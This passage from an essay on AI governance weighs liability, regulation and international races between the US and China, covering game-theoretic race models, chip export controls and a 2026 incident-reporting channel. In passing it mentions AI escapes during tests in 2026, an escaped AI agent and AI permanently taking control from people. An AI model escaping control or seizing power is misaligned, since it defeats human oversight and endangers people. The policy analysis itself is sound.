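More money would not solve the problem of the largest harms. If an AI system killed most people or permanently took control from them, there might be no court to hear the case and no insurer to pay. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such a disaster. Even after a smaller catastrophe, compensation can't reverse deaths, although it can pay to rebuild a power grid.

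Weil proposes punitive damages and Trout proposes state premiums, both to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Either way, a court, an insurer or an agency has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A regulator would need the same estimate. For the largest harms, liability therefore loses its main advantage over regulation, which is that a court can wait and measure the damage.

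A premium also lets any developer that can afford it go ahead. A developer may pay and continue if it underestimates the danger or thinks a rival will take the same risk anyway. For a harm that no payment could compensate for, someone has to be able to refuse permission before the developer trains or releases the model.

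## What happens when rivals are in other countries?

A government can refuse permission only to developers within its reach. Suppose the younger rival in the release decision is in another country. A national law makes the careful developer wait three months, while the rival releases its model, signs up the customers and uses the model to build a better one. The dangerous capability exists anyway, and the government can't inspect the company that now leads. If the rival's country is also a military competitor, losing the lead may do far more harm than losing the sales.

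President Trump told CBS in November, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He said he didn't "mind guardrails", but he rejected rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)).

Companies have used the same argument against other rules. Navigating AI Risks' 2023 newsletter article *Regulate or Compete?* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that strict privacy rules on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. That history is a reason for suspicion, but the argument could still be right about AI.

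### Which approaches reach a foreign developer?

Regulation doesn't reach developers in other countries unless a government makes compliance a condition of market access. The EU can bar a model from its market, but a foreign developer can still sell the model at home or use it privately. A ban is also weak against open-weight models, which anyone can download once the developer has published them.

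Self-regulation crosses borders more easily. China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments alongside its American competitors, although the White House Accord has only American signatories. However, a company that depends on state support will probably break such commitments if the state wants it to hurry.

Incentives work only on developers that a country can sue, tax or insure. Suppose a foreign developer has $200 million of property in the country where its model causes a $50 billion blackout. Even if the victims win every case, they can collect only $200 million unless foreign courts help them. If the chance of such a blackout is 1%, liability adds $2 million to the foreign developer's expected costs, but it adds $500 million for a domestic developer that can pay in full. The objection about foreign rivals is therefore strong against liability but much weaker against subsidies and prizes,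 which pay domestic developers for safety.

### How far behind is China?

A country with a long lead can accept some delay without falling behind. If American developers were a year ahead of foreign rivals, a careful developer could wait three months and still release its model before those rivals did, but it couldn't if the lead were only two months.

Trump says the United States is "leading number one" in AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Polyakova also puts the United States ahead in every component of AI, from chips to talent, but thinks Chinese investment and theft of intellectual property are starting to add up.

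None of them gives the gap between the two countries' best models in months, which a decision about delay requires. A lead in chips is only a rough guide to that gap, because a company with worse chips can use more of them or find better training methods. Bessent also says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, so those models can do harm even if they trail. It is also hard to argue both that the lead is large and that a short delay would lose it.

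The gap between American models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, also matters. President Xi Jinping has urged other countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Holding back an American model that can break into power plants gives the plants time to repair their systems, but only until a downloadable model from any country can do the same. After that, holding the American model back protects few people.

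### Does China have guardrails?

China does regulate AI, contrary to Trump's claim. Navigating AI Risks described a 2022 regulation that made companies submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms to the government. A year earlier, a wider crackdown on Chinese technology companies had cut their market value by about $1 trillion. A government that put technological leadership above everything else would probably not have done that.

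China has since added rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. Xiao Qian, a deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, told the state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times) in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China has also written dedicated rules for AI agents and now has a fairly complete system of AI regulation.

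But these rules only partly answer the objection, because they deal largely with what AI says to users and how it treats them. A Chinese developer could follow a rule about human-like chatbots and still release a model that helps someone black out a foreign city. Chinese companies do face regulation, so an American safety law wouldn't burden only American firms. But that doesn't mean China's rules already control the most dangerous capabilities.

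### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Polyakova argues that Europe's focus on risk has slowed AI adoption there and limited European companies' ability to build frontier models. She doesn't name any company that left Europe or any product that was withheld from it. The duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when European developers were already well behind American ones, so those duties can't be the main cause of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that they wanted to stay in the European market, though they could still release products there late or in reduced versions.

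Moving abroad would also be hard for an American frontier developer. After his trip to Asia in November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country and announced penalties for those that try (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). If he enforces the ban, the computing power will stay where American law applies.

Rules can help an industry too. In the early 1970s, American credit card companies made customers pay for fraud. Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, and the payment networks, which now bore the losses, developed fraud detection systems that were among the first commercial uses of neural networks. Navigating AI Risks cites this case as evidence that the choice is not simply between regulation and leadership.

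*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls that supposed choice the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues from the history of nuclear power and biotechnology that governance strengthens lasting technological leadership. The claim is probably true of rules that prevent an accident from turning the public against an industry, but it is less convincing for a rule that delays the leading developer by a year.

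### When better safety leads to more risk

Two models treat the race as one between countries. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) imagine two states that each want to be first to use a powerful new technology. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger, but deploying it earlier risks a disaster that harms both states.

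In the model, winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing falls in between. The table shows one example in which the leader is one step ahead and enmity is 0.3, which makes losing three-tenths as bad as a disaster. The last column follows from the model's rules, and where more than one outcome is stable, the table gives the safest.

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
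|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful versions | 9% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful versions at once | 16% |
| 5% | Both deploy their most powerful versions at once | 5% |

Safety research that cuts the danger of a rushed deployment from 25% to 15% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because the rival states no longer think it worth waiting. Once both are rushing, further safety research makes a disaster less likely. Fierce rivals rush even when the danger is high, so safety research is more likely to help when the rivalry is fierce than when it is mild.

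This supports the objection's claim that rivalry can cancel a country's safety efforts, but it doesn't show that regulation makes matters worse. In the model, each state's research advances at a fixed average rate, so racing means deploying too early. A law against early deployment would address that, at least in one country. The model also leaves out agreements in which states punish each other for violations.

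A second result is that the danger can rise or fall when the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. A rule that let China close the gap could then make the race more dangerous, as the objection predicts. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, it gambles, and becomes more careful after catching up because it can then get the same performance at less risk. In that case, protecting America's lead could keep China in the position where it is most tempted to gamble.

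Stafford and colleagues would rather reduce enmity than help the laggard, because in their model less enmity never increases the risk.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. It adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so that a state with worse performance sometimes wins. "Decisiveness" measures how much a small advantage in performance affects the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6 and an 88% chance at 20.

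Two states have less reason to cut corners if they can see that their capabilities are far apart, because doing so would hardly change who wins, but both cut safety sharply if they can see that they are level. In the main example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information thus applies mainly to highly decisive races, in which a tiny lead settles the outcome.

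The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can mislead a country. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

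Emery-Xu and colleagues support the objection in one respect. In their model, if democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, a democracy is less careful against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. AI fits this second case, since the escapes of 2026 happened during tests.

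The model weakens the claim that a country should drop its safeguards because its rival might be ahead, since the country would often do better to find out whether the rival is ahead. The best time to find out is early, while progress is still uncertain and a small lead matters little. Near the end of a close race, the same information could make both sides less careful. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker and assumes that both know how decisive the race is. The American and Chinese governments don't know how decisive their race is.

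### Market access and chips as leverage

A country can make foreign developers follow its rules by threatening to shut them out of its market, but the strength of the threat depends on the size of that market. Suppose a foreign developer sells $4 billion of AI services a year and would lose $600 million by delaying a model, as in the release decision. If a country with 5% of its sales threatened to shut the developer out for a year, the developer would stand to lose only $200 million and would ignore the threat. If a group of countries with 20% of its sales made the same threat, the developer would stand to lose $800 million and would delay the model. Shared rules among allies would therefore have more influence abroad than separate national ones, though not over open-weight models or military projects.

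Chips give the United States a different kind of leverage, because training a frontier model takes many of them. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new limits to stop Chinese companies from using better American chips in overseas data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

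If chip controls work, they lengthen America's lead and make a domestic safety rule less of a disadvantage. A government that can slow its rival therefore has less reason to deregulate. But the controls don't make Chinese developers more careful, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, they could make a capable rival that has fallen behind more willing to take risks.

The controls may also become less effective. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, as China builds its own chips. Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. The United States could offer such sales in return for safety commitments it can verify, but Trump referred to the chips' age and attached no safety condition.

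### Limits that both sides can check

The most direct reply to the objection is a rule that covers both countries, which would also protect both from a disaster that would spread across borders. This is the argument for the international agreements in Amodei's plan.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It assumes that a pause is completely safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model, an uncontrolled superintelligence can be worse for a state than submitting to a rival that controls one. The more a government believes this, the less it expects to gain from a risky victory. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump called it in September, has no such reason to stop.

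Even two worried governments would need to check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that a pause between firms breaks down if either can race in secret for too long. States can hide projects better than companies can. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no routine inspections, and ran its weapons programme in closed cities left off most maps. For AI, inspectors might count chips and large data centres, but they would still miss some improvements in training methods, like those behind GPT-5.

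A deal could also reward the laggard for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both keep the pact because breaking it would end the exchange. When being ahead is very valuable, though, this can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar in that countries without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States would find such a trade difficult with AI, because much of what makes a civilian model useful also makes a military one stronger.

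### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

The US and Chinese governments have started with something much smaller: in September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither text limits what a developer may build.

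Trump opposed any slowdown at the time. On 14 September, he had dismissed calls for regulation, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). The day after the dialogue was announced, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

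By November the plans were a little more specific, and Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help each government understand the other's test results, and an incident channel could keep either one from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Neither would let either government check whether the other had slowed down.

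Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable. Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. They may have been able to agree on that promise because it would not set either country back in civilian AI. However, outsiders would find it very hard to check whether either country was keeping it.

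Trump's two statements conflict less than they seem to. He says he fears coming second to China, and a limit that China also obeys wouldn't put the United States second. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
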